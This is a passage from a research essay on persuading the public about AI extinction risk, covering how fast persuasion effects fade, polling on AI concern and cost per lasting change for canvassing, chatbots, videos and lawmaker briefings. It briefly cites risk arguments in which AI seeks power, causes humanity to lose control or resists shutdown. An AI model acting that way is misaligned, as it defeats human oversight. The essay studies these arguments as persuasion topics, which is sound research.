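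This pattern is more certain than the numbers, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments, with different AI models, participants and policies. The debaters picked the ten policies because they expected to argue them well. People may hold weaker opinions on such policies, and those opinions might fade faster or slower than opinions in general. A proper test would contact the same people several times, such as after a day, a week, a month and a year.

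### Two studies that found no fading

Some recent experiments found that the effects had not faded after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) tested whether an AI could make people more willing to recognise that they might be wrong. The AI explained intellectual humility to half of the 400 participants, asked them to apply it to situations and then asked them to come up with examples from their own lives. The other half had an unrelated conversation of the same length. On a seven-point scale, the first group gained 0.19 points more than the second, both immediately and 14 days later.

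According to the elaboration likelihood model, the effort of producing one's own examples should make a change last. But Mahjabin and Baten did not compare this conversation with an easier one, so they can't attribute any lasting change to the effort. This kind of humility is also a general attitude, and newspapers and colleagues were not arguing against it during those two weeks.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people, mostly of student age, talk with a chatbot about wrongdoing such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person had judged an act harshly and for strictness when they had judged it mildly. People's judgments moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the change was slightly larger two weeks later.

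This design makes it hard to separate persuasion from chance. Extreme ratings tend to become more moderate when people are asked again, as with the conspiracy believers, and here that drift was always in the direction the chatbot argued. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this explanation. But their comparison scenarios started near the middle of the scale, where there is little drift to detect.

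### Comparing the follow-ups

The table brings together the studies that measured an effect at least twice. Several come from experiments on canvassing, chatbots and trivia described earlier.

| Study | Dose | First measured effect | Last follow-up | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas advertisements, Gerber and colleagues | Up to three weeks of television advertising | 4.7 points | 1 week | None |
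| Chatbot on transgender rights, Crabtree and colleagues | About six exchanges | 3.9 points of warmth | 1 week | 43% |
| Intellectual humility, Mahjabin and Baten | One guided conversation | 0.19 on a seven-point scale | 2 weeks | 100% |
| Moral judgments, Teng and colleagues | Short conversations with a chatbot | 0.5 (lenient) and 1.3 (strict) on a nine-point scale | 2 weeks | Over 100% |
| Opinion pieces, Coppock and colleagues | Two to four minutes of reading | *d* = 0.28 to 0.70 | 30 days | About 50% |
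| Trivia, Henderson and colleagues | One reading | 0.68 on a seven-point scale | 1 month | 21% |
| 707 British political issues | Nine-minute conversation with GPT-4o | About 9 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chatbot on immigration, Costello and colleagues | One conversation | *d* = 0.12 | 5 weeks | Probably most |
| Conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues | Three rounds with an AI | About a 20% fall in belief | 2 months | No clear loss |
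| Psychology myths, Corbett and Tangen | Three rounds with an AI | 36.6 points | 2 months | 55% |
| Psychology myths, Corbett and Tangen | Textbook passage | 26.8 points | 2 months | 44% |
| Canvassing in Miami | About ten minutes | About 10 points, after three days | 3 months | No clear loss |
| Canvassing on immigration | About 11 minutes | *d* = 0.11, after a week | About 4.5 months | 73% |
| Policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues | Median of 14 minutes with an AI | 12.9 points | Median of 10 months | 14% |
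| Policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues | Median of 14 minutes with a person | 7.3 points | Median of 10 months | 5% |

The figures in the last column don't reliably rank the methods, because the studies started measuring at different times. Canvassing is near the top, but the canvassing researchers first measured opinions three days or a week after the conversation, when most of the fast loss may already have happened. If Coppock and colleagues had first surveyed their readers after ten days, they would have reported almost no fading by day 30. The share of canvassing's immediate effect that survived is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

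How long an effect lasts probably depends as much on the subject as on the method. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell and stayed down, perhaps because the AI gave people a reason they couldn't easily answer and few of them later heard a better case for the theory. People keep hearing the other side of a policy that politicians argue about every week, so a change of mind there may fade sooner.

Most of the effects that remained were also small in absolute terms. The immigration canvassing kept 73% of a very small effect, while the policy conversations with an AI kept 14% of a large one, a gain of nearly two points. If the standard deviation of those ratings is about 25 points, that is a *d* of 0.08, the same as the immigration canvassing at its last survey.

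### When the other side replies

People rarely hear only one argument about a subject. In 2010 Chong and Druckman reported two experiments in which people received opposing arguments either together or separated by days or weeks. Arguments received together cancelled each other out. When the arguments were separated, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the information held on to the view they had formed first.

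Because the effects fade, the order of two equally good arguments can determine the outcome. Suppose a warning about AI raises Marta's estimate of the risk by eight points and a sceptical article lowers it by eight. If she reads both on the same day, her estimate doesn't change. If she reads the sceptical article a month after the warning, when half of the warning's effect has gone, she ends up four points lower than she began. In the reverse order, she would end up four points higher.

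Hill and colleagues describe a similar result from Mitchell's study of imaginary election candidates. In older experiments, participants read all of a candidate's positions at once and weighed them fairly evenly. When Mitchell instead gave people one position a week, their opinion of the candidate depended mostly on the latest one.

These participants read what the researchers gave them, but outside an experiment people choose what they read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let some participants choose their own information about health care policy over several weeks. Those people kept the view they had formed from the first message and rejected later ones. Druckman and colleagues think this happened because they looked for information that agreed with their view, so their opinions lasted without their having weighed the other side. If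 AI risk works the same way, whether a person first hears a careful warning, a careful rebuttal or a joke about killer robots could matter for years.

In the deep canvassing trials, the gains on transgender rights and immigration held up better against an opposing message than the gains on jails did.

### Answering objections in advance

A persuader who expects counterarguments can raise them first, but doing so without answering them can backfire. In the AI Impacts polls, a list of counterarguments without any reply lowered risk estimates. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many experiments and found that messages that raised and rebutted objections persuaded people more than one-sided messages did, while messages that only mentioned objections persuaded people less.

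Discussing objections may matter most once the audience hears opposing arguments. In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published an experiment that, like AI risk, involved a forecast about a dangerous technology. American high school students heard a recorded programme arguing that the Soviet Union would not be able to make atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. One version gave only the case for this forecast, and the other also discussed the case against it. Both persuaded students about equally well. A week later, some of the students heard a programme arguing the opposite. Among them, the effect of the one-sided version almost vanished, while the effect of the two-sided version mostly survived.

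William McGuire, a social psychologist, developed this idea into inoculation theory in the early 1960s. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight the real one. McGuire similarly exposed people to a weak attack on one of their beliefs, for example that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, together with a rebuttal. They later resisted a strong attack better than people who had only read arguments in favour of brushing. McGuire thought people who had never heard a belief challenged had no practice defending it and no reason to prepare.

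A speaker on AI risk could use inoculation by saying, "You'll hear that we can always switch the machine off. Here is why that may be harder than it sounds." A sceptic could use it just as easily, by telling an audience that people who sell AI benefit when their product seems powerful enough to end the world. Either way, listeners become harder to persuade, even with a good argument. Most modern inoculation research concerns false claims about subjects such as vaccines and climate change, where researchers know which side they want people to resist. Experts disagree about AI risk, and making a view on it more durable does not make it more accurate.

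### Reminders

Inoculation also wears off. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with almost 12,000 participants. The experiments used texts, videos or a game to teach people to recognise misleading techniques. The texts and videos could still be effective after a month, while the game's effect faded sooner. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson strengthened the effect again. Maertens and colleagues conclude that people lose their resistance largely because they forget what they learned.

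Repeated messages can also sustain an effect even if each one fades. Hill and colleagues estimate that in a presidential race where one side ran twice as many advertisements as the other, the last week's advertisements contributed about as much to the final gap as those from the previous five weeks combined. Each early advertisement had lost most of its effect by then, but there were many of them. By contrast, a one-off government report on pensions had no lasting effect on opinion. Steady news coverage of AI could similarly keep many people worried who would stop worrying within weeks if the coverage stopped.

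Reminders also make it harder to measure how fast effects fade. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about the environment with one of several AI characters, to use a text chatbot or to have no conversation. The characters included a talking beluga whale and an imitation of the climate activist Greta Thunberg. When 287 people returned two months later, only the group that had talked with the whale still chose greener products than the control group in an imaginary shop. But the researchers had offered another session with the same character in the meantime, so the result may reflect the second session more than a lasting effect of the first.

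Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or add to it. The answer matters for chatbots because a person may talk to one every day. A second visit may help a volunteer campaign more than a longer first one, but none of the canvassing experiments described here randomly assigned some voters to a repeat visit.

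## Does AI risk behave like the issues these methods were tested on?

Researchers tested deep canvassing on subjects such as immigration, abortion and transgender rights, and chatbots mostly on conspiracy theories and government policy. AI risk differs from these subjects in two ways that could affect how well persuasion works. First, the argument that the risk is real has several steps and concerns something that has never happened. Second, most Americans say they are worried about AI risk, but very few put AI among the issues that matter most to them.

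### An argument with several steps

In a 2022 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the case for AI risk into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
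| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives a risk of about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to over 10%. Suppose Marta, the imaginary pharmacist, accepts the original figures until an article persuades her to raise the third step from 40% to 60%. Her overall estimate rises only from about 5% to just under 8%, although her opinion of that step has changed a lot. If she thought any one step nearly impossible, she could reject the conclusion without considering the other five.

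Some reviewers of Carlsmith's report, including Soares, thought the risk was far higher. One objection is that splitting a claim into steps biases the estimate downwards, because people seldom give any step a probability close to 100%.

A deep canvasser's argument is much shorter than the argument for AI risk. Ruth, the imaginary canvasser, asked Paul to make only one connection, between his landlord's patience and the young immigrants. People who warn about pandemics can point to past ones, but people who warn about AI have only laboratory tests and small incidents, and must argue that these resemble the start of something far worse. That may be why the sceptical forecasters wanted real demonstrations.

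### Weakly held opinions

Many people will give an opinion on a subject they have hardly considered. In 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues reported asking Americans about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion.

The political scientist Philip Converse studied surveys that put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On abstract matters, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people switched sides between surveys, almost at random. The overall split hardly changed, because the switches cancelled out.

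Opinions like these change easily because people have few reasons for holding them. They can change back just as easily, as the elaboration likelihood model also predicts. That may be true of the newcomers at Harvard.

Estimates of AI risk show some signs of being weakly held. In the AI Impacts polls, the answer format affected people's estimates, and about a third of people changed theirs after one short argument. But overall levels of concern can be steady. In spring 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. When it repeated the poll with different wording, and without the preceding questions that might have made people think badly of AI, 46% were concerned, almost the same as before. This doesn't show that individuals held firm opinions, because Converse's totals were also steady while individuals' answers changed.

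Party loyalty can make opinions harder to change, but so far it has had little of that effect on opinions about AI. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, found that 51% of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Views on climate change were also once less divided by party. In the late 1990s Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun, but by 2008 they were more than 30 points apart.

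AI may be starting to divide the parties too. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The gap was smaller on a different question in a *Politico* poll the same month, where 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). If the parties take opposite sides, changing people's views of AI risk will probably become harder.

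### What explaining a mechanism did for climate change

Climate change is probably the best-studied issue that, like AI risk, requires people to follow a technical explanation. In 2016 the cognitive scientists Michael Ranney and Dav Clark published seven experiments on it and found that almost no Americans could explain how global warming works, although the explanation is short. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground. The ground gives off infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb, so heat escapes more slowly.

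Teaching people the mechanism of climate change took between two and 45 minutes. It improved their understanding, which stayed higher in later tests, and made both liberals and conservatives more likely to accept that climate change is real. In the sixth experiment, people became more accepting after reading seven relevant statistics, with no explanation of the mechanism. In the seventh, misleading statistics made them less accepting. Understanding the mechanism may help, but statistics alone also changed people's views, in either direction.

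Most tests of this explanation come from Ranney's own group. Large studies of other kinds of climate information have found that it changes people's knowledge more than their views on what should be done. In an experiment in 27 countries, reported in 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This made people's estimates of the scientists' agreement more accurate (*d* of about 0.5) but raised their own belief in climate change by a *d* of only about 0.1. It did not increase their support for public action.

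Nyhan and colleagues ran a longer experiment in which people read real climate coverage. Science articles made readers' beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action. But these effects soon faded, and sceptical opinion pieces weakened them.

Asking people to explain a mechanism themselves has had less success. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a carbon trading scheme would work. People realised they understood less than they had thought, and their positions became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in three preregistered studies published in 2021. People again lowered their ratings of their own understanding, but did not moderate their positions.

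A short explanation of how an AI system might resist being shut down would probably teach people something too. But Ranney and Clark's participants were learning settled physics, which gives anyone who understands it good reason to accept the conclusion. People can understand the shutdown argument and still think it is wrong, as several sceptical forecasters did.

### How many people are worried?

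Many Americans are concerned about AI, but how many depends on the question. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk.

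The survey question doesn't ask how likely the threat is, and someone who puts the chance at 1% can be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible. "Could potentially threaten" is also weak wording, since something can threaten human survival without ending it. That may partly explain why the figure is so much higher than YouGov's 46% in 2023, when the question was about AI causing the end of the human race.

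Questions about likelihood also give very different results:

- SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as reported by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
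- Landymore puts the share who saw at least a "moderate" chance in the *Politico* poll at about two thirds, including 17% who were "almost certain".

The polls asked different people different questions with different answer choices, so they don't show that the fear halved between October and June and then more than doubled by September. To some people, "destroy humanity" may mean ruining society, which is easier to imagine than killing everyone.

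A general question can produce less concern than a specific one. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so anyone worried that AI will end humanity should also worry that a technology will. Naming AI probably reminds people of a danger they would not otherwise have thought of.

How pollsters recruit people also matters. Roser excludes polls of people who volunteered for a panel. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a panel it had recruited at random. YouGov uses volunteers, so some of the most extreme answers about human extinction in its polls may be careless.

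### How few rank AI first

Pollsters also measure how much an issue matters to people, and AI usually ranks low. In October 2026, 85% of adults in an AP-NORC poll said the economy was among the most important issues for their vote in the congressional elections, and 35% said AI was, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In July, Pew asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI is not among them.

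The more a question forces people to choose, the lower AI comes:

| Poll (2026) | What people had to do | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | Rate their concern about each of several economic matters | 49% "very concerned" about AI's role in the economy |
| AP-NORC, October | Say which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% |
| Gallup, October | Rate the importance of each issue to their vote | 30% "extremely important", for data centre construction |
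| The Argument, May–June | Name their top two issues | 6% |
| Pew, July | Name one issue in their own words | Under 4% |

When people rate each issue separately, they can call all of them important. In Pew's July survey, 49% of respondents were very concerned about AI's role in the economy and 54% about the price of electricity. When people can name only one issue, AI competes with the cost of living, and the count for AI leaves out anyone who would have ranked it fourth.

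Some surveys make AI look more important. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. It still ranked only 29th out of 39 issues. This is possible because AI started so low, and because well-known causes such as climate change also rank low when people compare them with prices and health care.

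None of these figures measures how much priority people give AI risk, because "AI" also covers jobs, electricity bills and noisy data centres. According to Gallup, 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who support building data centres in their area. Many of the 35% in the AP-NORC poll were presumably thinking about issues like these, so the priority of extinction risk is probably lower still.

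### Accepting a risk and ranking it

Jain's poll is useful because it asked the same voters how likely they thought extinction from AI was and which issues they ranked highest. It found that 27% thought extinction was likely, including 25% who did not put AI among their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so did, which means that about 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else.

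Rounding makes these shares uncertain, but the gap between the groups is evidently small. Persuading people of a risk is a separate task from making it a priority for them. If believing that AI will probably kill everyone hardly affects how people rank the issue, then raising Marta's estimate from 5% to 15% is unlikely to put AI near the top of her list.

People can also accept that AI poses a risk without ranking it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, quotes people who objected to the Center for AI Safety's use of that comparison. One called AI "nothing compared to wars or pandemics". Rethink Priorities suggests that some of them might still support action to reduce the risk, and that comparisons with other major threats might provoke a backlash.

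Jain attributes the low ranking to the danger staying theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives. For most industries, voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

### What news coverage does

Political scientists have long suspected that the news affects which issues people think about more than it affects their opinions on those issues. In 1982 Shanto Iyengar and colleagues tested the first part of this idea by editing television news programmes. People who spent a week watching broadcasts with extra stories about an issue, such as defence, came to rank that issue as more important.

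Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White ran a much larger experiment, published in *Science* in 2017. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them influence when some articles appeared. For each test, a few outlets agreed to publish articles on a broad subject, such as immigration or climate, in the same week. The researchers picked two weeks in which they expected similar news and tossed a coin to decide which week the articles would run. They then counted Twitter posts on the subject in both weeks.

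The articles produced about 13,000 extra posts over the week, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's posts on the subject, or an increase of about 9% across the seven days. This is a lot for a handful of small outlets, but the articles changed the balance of opinion in the posts only slightly. The results cover one week and only people who post about politics, so they can't show whether the public as a whole came to care more or for how long.

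This suggests that a run of articles could make people talk about AI risk more without making them think it is more likely. The extra talk could also be sceptical. Marta might hear about AI extinction every day for a week because her colleagues are making fun of it.

### ChatGPT and the rise that lasted

Events can change people's views and how important an issue is to them at the same time. The best evidence is the timing of the rise in concern in Pew's surveys. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and still only 38% in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was 52% by August 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

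Nearly all of the rise therefore came within eight months, and it lasted for three years. Most of the experimental effects faded by half or more within a month. One likely reason for the difference is that people kept using ChatGPT and reading about it, whereas Marta read her article once.

Pew's figures can't show that ChatGPT caused the rise. In the same eight months, OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, not extinction. Surveys that track views on AI risk over time would be better, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run surveys on AI are rare. It names two recurring YouGov surveys, one on whether workers fear automation of their jobs and one on whether robots will surpass human intelligence.

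### The resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Sunil, 2026). A senior safety researcher then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, according to SmarterArticles. CBS, the BBC and the *Guardian* covered it.

Polls from the following weeks show high concern, but they are poor evidence that the news caused it. YouGov reported that concerns were rising quickly in its survey of 18 to 21 September. But Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% already held that view in May. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives a figure of 64% from an AP-NORC poll in October. The May and October polls came from different pollsters and used different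 methods, so they don't show that concern fell either.

The resignation's effect is also hard to isolate because, within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of rival companies backed the idea.

No pollster appears to have published the public's answers to the same question about extinction from shortly before September, shortly afterwards and months later. By early December fewer than three months had passed, so it is too soon to know whether any rise will last as the 2023 rise did.

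### Evidence that people see for themselves

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many leading AI researchers at length, said he now expects AI to match the best human experts much sooner than he previously thought. He attributes this largely to AI's advances in mathematics. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months, without an organised debate, and may have been reacting to similar evidence.

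Years of interviews may have helped Patel see why the mathematics mattered, so this case doesn't show that conversation is useless. It is also only one person's account. Patel's announcement was about how soon powerful AI will arrive, which is only part of the case for AI risk. Someone could accept the new date and still expect the results to be good.

Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI salient to the wider public. Jain compares AI with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until afterward. Polls taken now might similarly understate how much voters would care about AI after a serious accident. The comparison is limited because Americans had argued about abortion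 for decades and most already knew what they thought.

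## What does each approach cost per lasting change?

Nobody appears to have measured what it costs to change someone's view of AI risk and keep it changed. On other subjects, published estimates range from about $50 to $3,000 per person. Much of that range comes from differing guesses about how people behave when researchers aren't paying for their attention.

### The calculation

The number of lasting changes is the number of people reached, times the share persuaded at first, times the share of those who stay persuaded. The cost per lasting change is the total cost divided by that number. For example, if a campaign spends $10,000 to reach 5,000 people, persuades 4% of them, and half of those are still persuaded months later, it produces 100 lasting changes at $100 each.

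| Quantity | Meaning | What researchers know for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | People who take in the message, not everyone who was offered it | Counts of video views and meetings |
| Immediate effect | Rise in the share of people who hold a view, compared with a control group | Very little |
| Share retained | Later effect divided by the immediate one | Nothing |
| Cost | All spending, including staff time and the search for participants | Rough estimates for videos, staff numbers for briefings |

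The effect here is the change in the share of people who hold a view. Most AI risk studies instead report the change in the average estimate, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. To use the calculation for AI risk, a researcher has to choose a dividing line, such as agreeing that the risk should be a global priority. The calculation also works for a sceptic who wants people to cross the line in the other direction.

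### Canvassers' time

The best-known cost figures for canvassing are for getting people to vote at all. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing Is $19 per Vote, Research Finds* gives the example of a canvasser who earns $16 an hour and reaches 12 people an hour, which costs $1.33 per contact. One extra person votes for every 14 contacts, so each extra vote costs about $19. The World (2016) reports a later estimate of $31 per vote for door-to-door canvassing and $91 to $137 for direct mail.

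Changing which candidate people choose costs far more. Broockman, the deep canvassing researcher, told WARC, a marketing research service, that his best guess was about $3,000 per vote in races between parties.

There appears to be no published figure for the cost of a completed deep canvassing conversation. Fleischer and colleagues use $10 per contact as an illustration, so winning five votes per 100 contacts costs $200 per vote. They also report that one programme reached only 25% fewer people than conventional canvassing. The baseline for that comparison can't be 12 people an hour, because a canvasser can't fit nine ten-minute conversations into an hour. At three conversations an hour, an hourly wage of $16 comes to $5.33 per conversation, so $10 is plausible once a campaign adds training, supervision and travel.

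The measured effects give a wider range of costs than the illustration. In Miami, the conversations changed roughly seven minds per 100 people who opened the door, by the campaigners' own calculation. At $10 per contact, that is about $140 per changed mind. In the later immigration trial, the share of policies that people supported rose by only about two points, which would mean about $500 per new supporter. Researchers measured both effects at least three days after the conversations, so some of the fading had already happened.

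Costs for telephone deep canvassing are also missing. The 2020 campaign for Joe Biden gained about 3.1 supporters per 100 completed calls, so each supporter gained would cost about $320 at $10 per completed call, or about $160 at $5. Callers don't travel, but they spend much of their time on calls that nobody answers.

### Chatbots against advertisements

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of finding people. They first randomly assigned 5,198 paid participants to several conditions. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions based on deep canvassing training materials. A placebo group watched an unrelated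 video.

The video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 points immediately and about five points after five weeks, so roughly 38% of the initial gain lasted. If the effects are equal, the method that costs less per person reached also costs less per lasting change.

A conversation cost $2.39 when Chen and colleagues recruited through Prolific and $3.68 when they advertised on Meta's platforms without offering payment. Dividing these costs by the five-point effect gives $48 to $74 per lasting supporter. Running the AI model cost only about five cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on recruitment. A third method, a Meta advertisement that offered $1 for a chat, cost $53 per supporter counting everyone who sent at least one message, or about $73 counting only people who sent two or more.

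Chen and colleagues estimated that video advertisements cost $100 per supporter. They assumed a high price of $50 per thousand showings and that an advertisement has only 1% of its experimental effect on people who see it in ordinary life. That 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they surveyed. The median guess, 14%, would lower the cost to about $7. They made no such reduction for the chatbot, and they acknowledge both choices. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to about $340–$530 per supporter.

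The published comparison favours chatbots because of one assumption, and replacing that assumption with a mid-range expert guess reverses the result. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three policies, real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements were again about as persuasive as the chatbot.

### Most people don't start the conversation

Participants in the study with the champion debaters talked for a median of 14 minutes, but they had signed up to take part. Marta, the imaginary pharmacist, would probably scroll past an advertisement inviting her to discuss human extinction with a chatbot.

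Chen and colleagues found that 73 of the 8,253 people who saw their advertisement offering $1 for a chat, or 0.9%, sent two or more messages. A five-point effect on those 73 people averages about 0.04 points across everyone who saw the advertisement. That is close to the 0.05 points they assumed for each person who saw a video advertisement. An approach that strongly affects a few people can therefore have a similar average effect to one that slightly affects many.

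Uptake also limits how many people a campaign can persuade. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000 if people kept responding at the same rate. The Meta total would probably be lower, because people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than Prolific participants did.

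### Minutes of AI safety video

In 2025, Chen and Abramovitch collected costs and viewing figures for a range of AI safety video channels in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. Their analysis measures viewing time rather than changes of view. Austin Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds some of these videos, and is not the Chen of the chatbot study.

Weighted minutes are the minutes people watched multiplied by three weights, for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how far the assessor agrees with that message. The last weight runs from −1 to 1, so a video arguing for faster AI development could score below zero. By this measure, good channels yield 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video yields about eight unweighted minutes per dollar.

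Much of that gap comes from the weights. Chen and Abramovitch estimate that Robert Miles's videos drew 31.6 million minutes of viewing for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar before weighting. According to a creator who commented on their analysis, they gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, which alone would raise that figure to about 380.

The data are also uncertain. The same creator said that the analysis had overstated the cost of his short videos threefold and understated their viewing time about tenfold, and that correcting this raised his score from 18 to 389. He also said that people watch about 12% of his most popular podcasts, while the analysis generally assumed 33%. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* gives about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar across the field, but it is a pitch for a programme that would pay people to make such videos. All these figures are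 averages over past spending, and additional spending may achieve less per dollar.

### A video for many or a conversation with few

This example compares two ways to spend $10,000 on persuading people that AI risk should be a global priority. The video gets 30 minutes of viewing per dollar, which is close to Miles's rate. The other inputs are assumptions.

| | Five-minute video | Half-hour conversation |
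|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | 17 cents | $25 (assumed) |
| People reached | 60,000 | 400 |
| Immediate effect | 0.2 points (assumed) | 10 points (assumed) |
| People changed at first | 120 | 40 |

The ten points match the Miami campaigners' claim that full conversations change one mind in ten, although nobody knows whether conversations about AI risk would do as well. The 0.2 points come from the 1.3-point rise in the AI Impacts poll, reduced to 14% of its size to account for people who aren't in a study. That rise was in average risk estimates, so it is only a stand-in for a change in the share of people holding a view. The example also counts three people who each watch a third of the video as one viewer.

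| Share retained | Cost per lasting change, video | Cost per lasting change, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $833 | $2,500 |
| 20% | $417 | $1,250 |
| 40% | $208 | $625 |
| 60% | $139 | $417 |
| 80% | $104 | $313 |

If both keep the same share of their effect, the video costs a third as much per lasting change. The conversation is cheaper only if it keeps more than three times as large a share. If it keeps 60%, for example, it is cheaper as long as the video keeps less than 20%. The video could plausibly keep more or less than that, since the Texas advertisements lost their whole effect within a week, while opinion pieces kept about half of theirs for a month.

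The comparison depends even more on the video's assumed effect than on the share of its changes that last. Without the reduction to 14%, the video would change 780 people's minds at first, and the conversation would need to retain almost 20 times as large a share of its changes to match it. With the lowest expert guess of 1%, the video would change about eight people's minds, and the conversation would produce more lasting changes unless the video retained more than five times as large a share. An experiment that showed a video to people in their ordinary feeds, with a random control group and a follow-up survey, would narrow this range more than another study of paid participants.

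### Briefing lawmakers

The calculation counts everyone's opinion equally, but a campaigner may care much more about changing the mind of a lawmaker or an AI researcher. Chen and Abramovitch account for this with an audience weight, which is 1 for an average person and could be as high as a billion for an audience consisting only of the US president. The choice of weight largely determines which approach is more cost-effective.

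ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has published the most about persuading a small, powerful audience. Its staff contact lawmakers without an introduction, explain the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a statement. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the British lawmakers she met signed. The briefings lasted about 45 minutes, and most of the lawmakers knew little about AI. By March 2026, ControlAI (2026) put the share at about one in two.

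Signing a statement is in some ways a better measure than a survey answer. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez points out that politicians are too polite to call a briefing a waste of time, whereas signing exposes them to public criticism. Parliamentary staff had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but García Martínez reports that over 100 lawmakers had done so by February 2026.

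But a signature doesn't show how high a lawmaker thinks the risk is. The statement's first sentence only reports that scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The rest says that superintelligent AI would compromise security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. As with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, people with very different risk estimates could sign it, and so could a lawmaker who mainly wants AI companies regulated. ControlAI has not published lawmakers' risk estimates from before and after the briefings.

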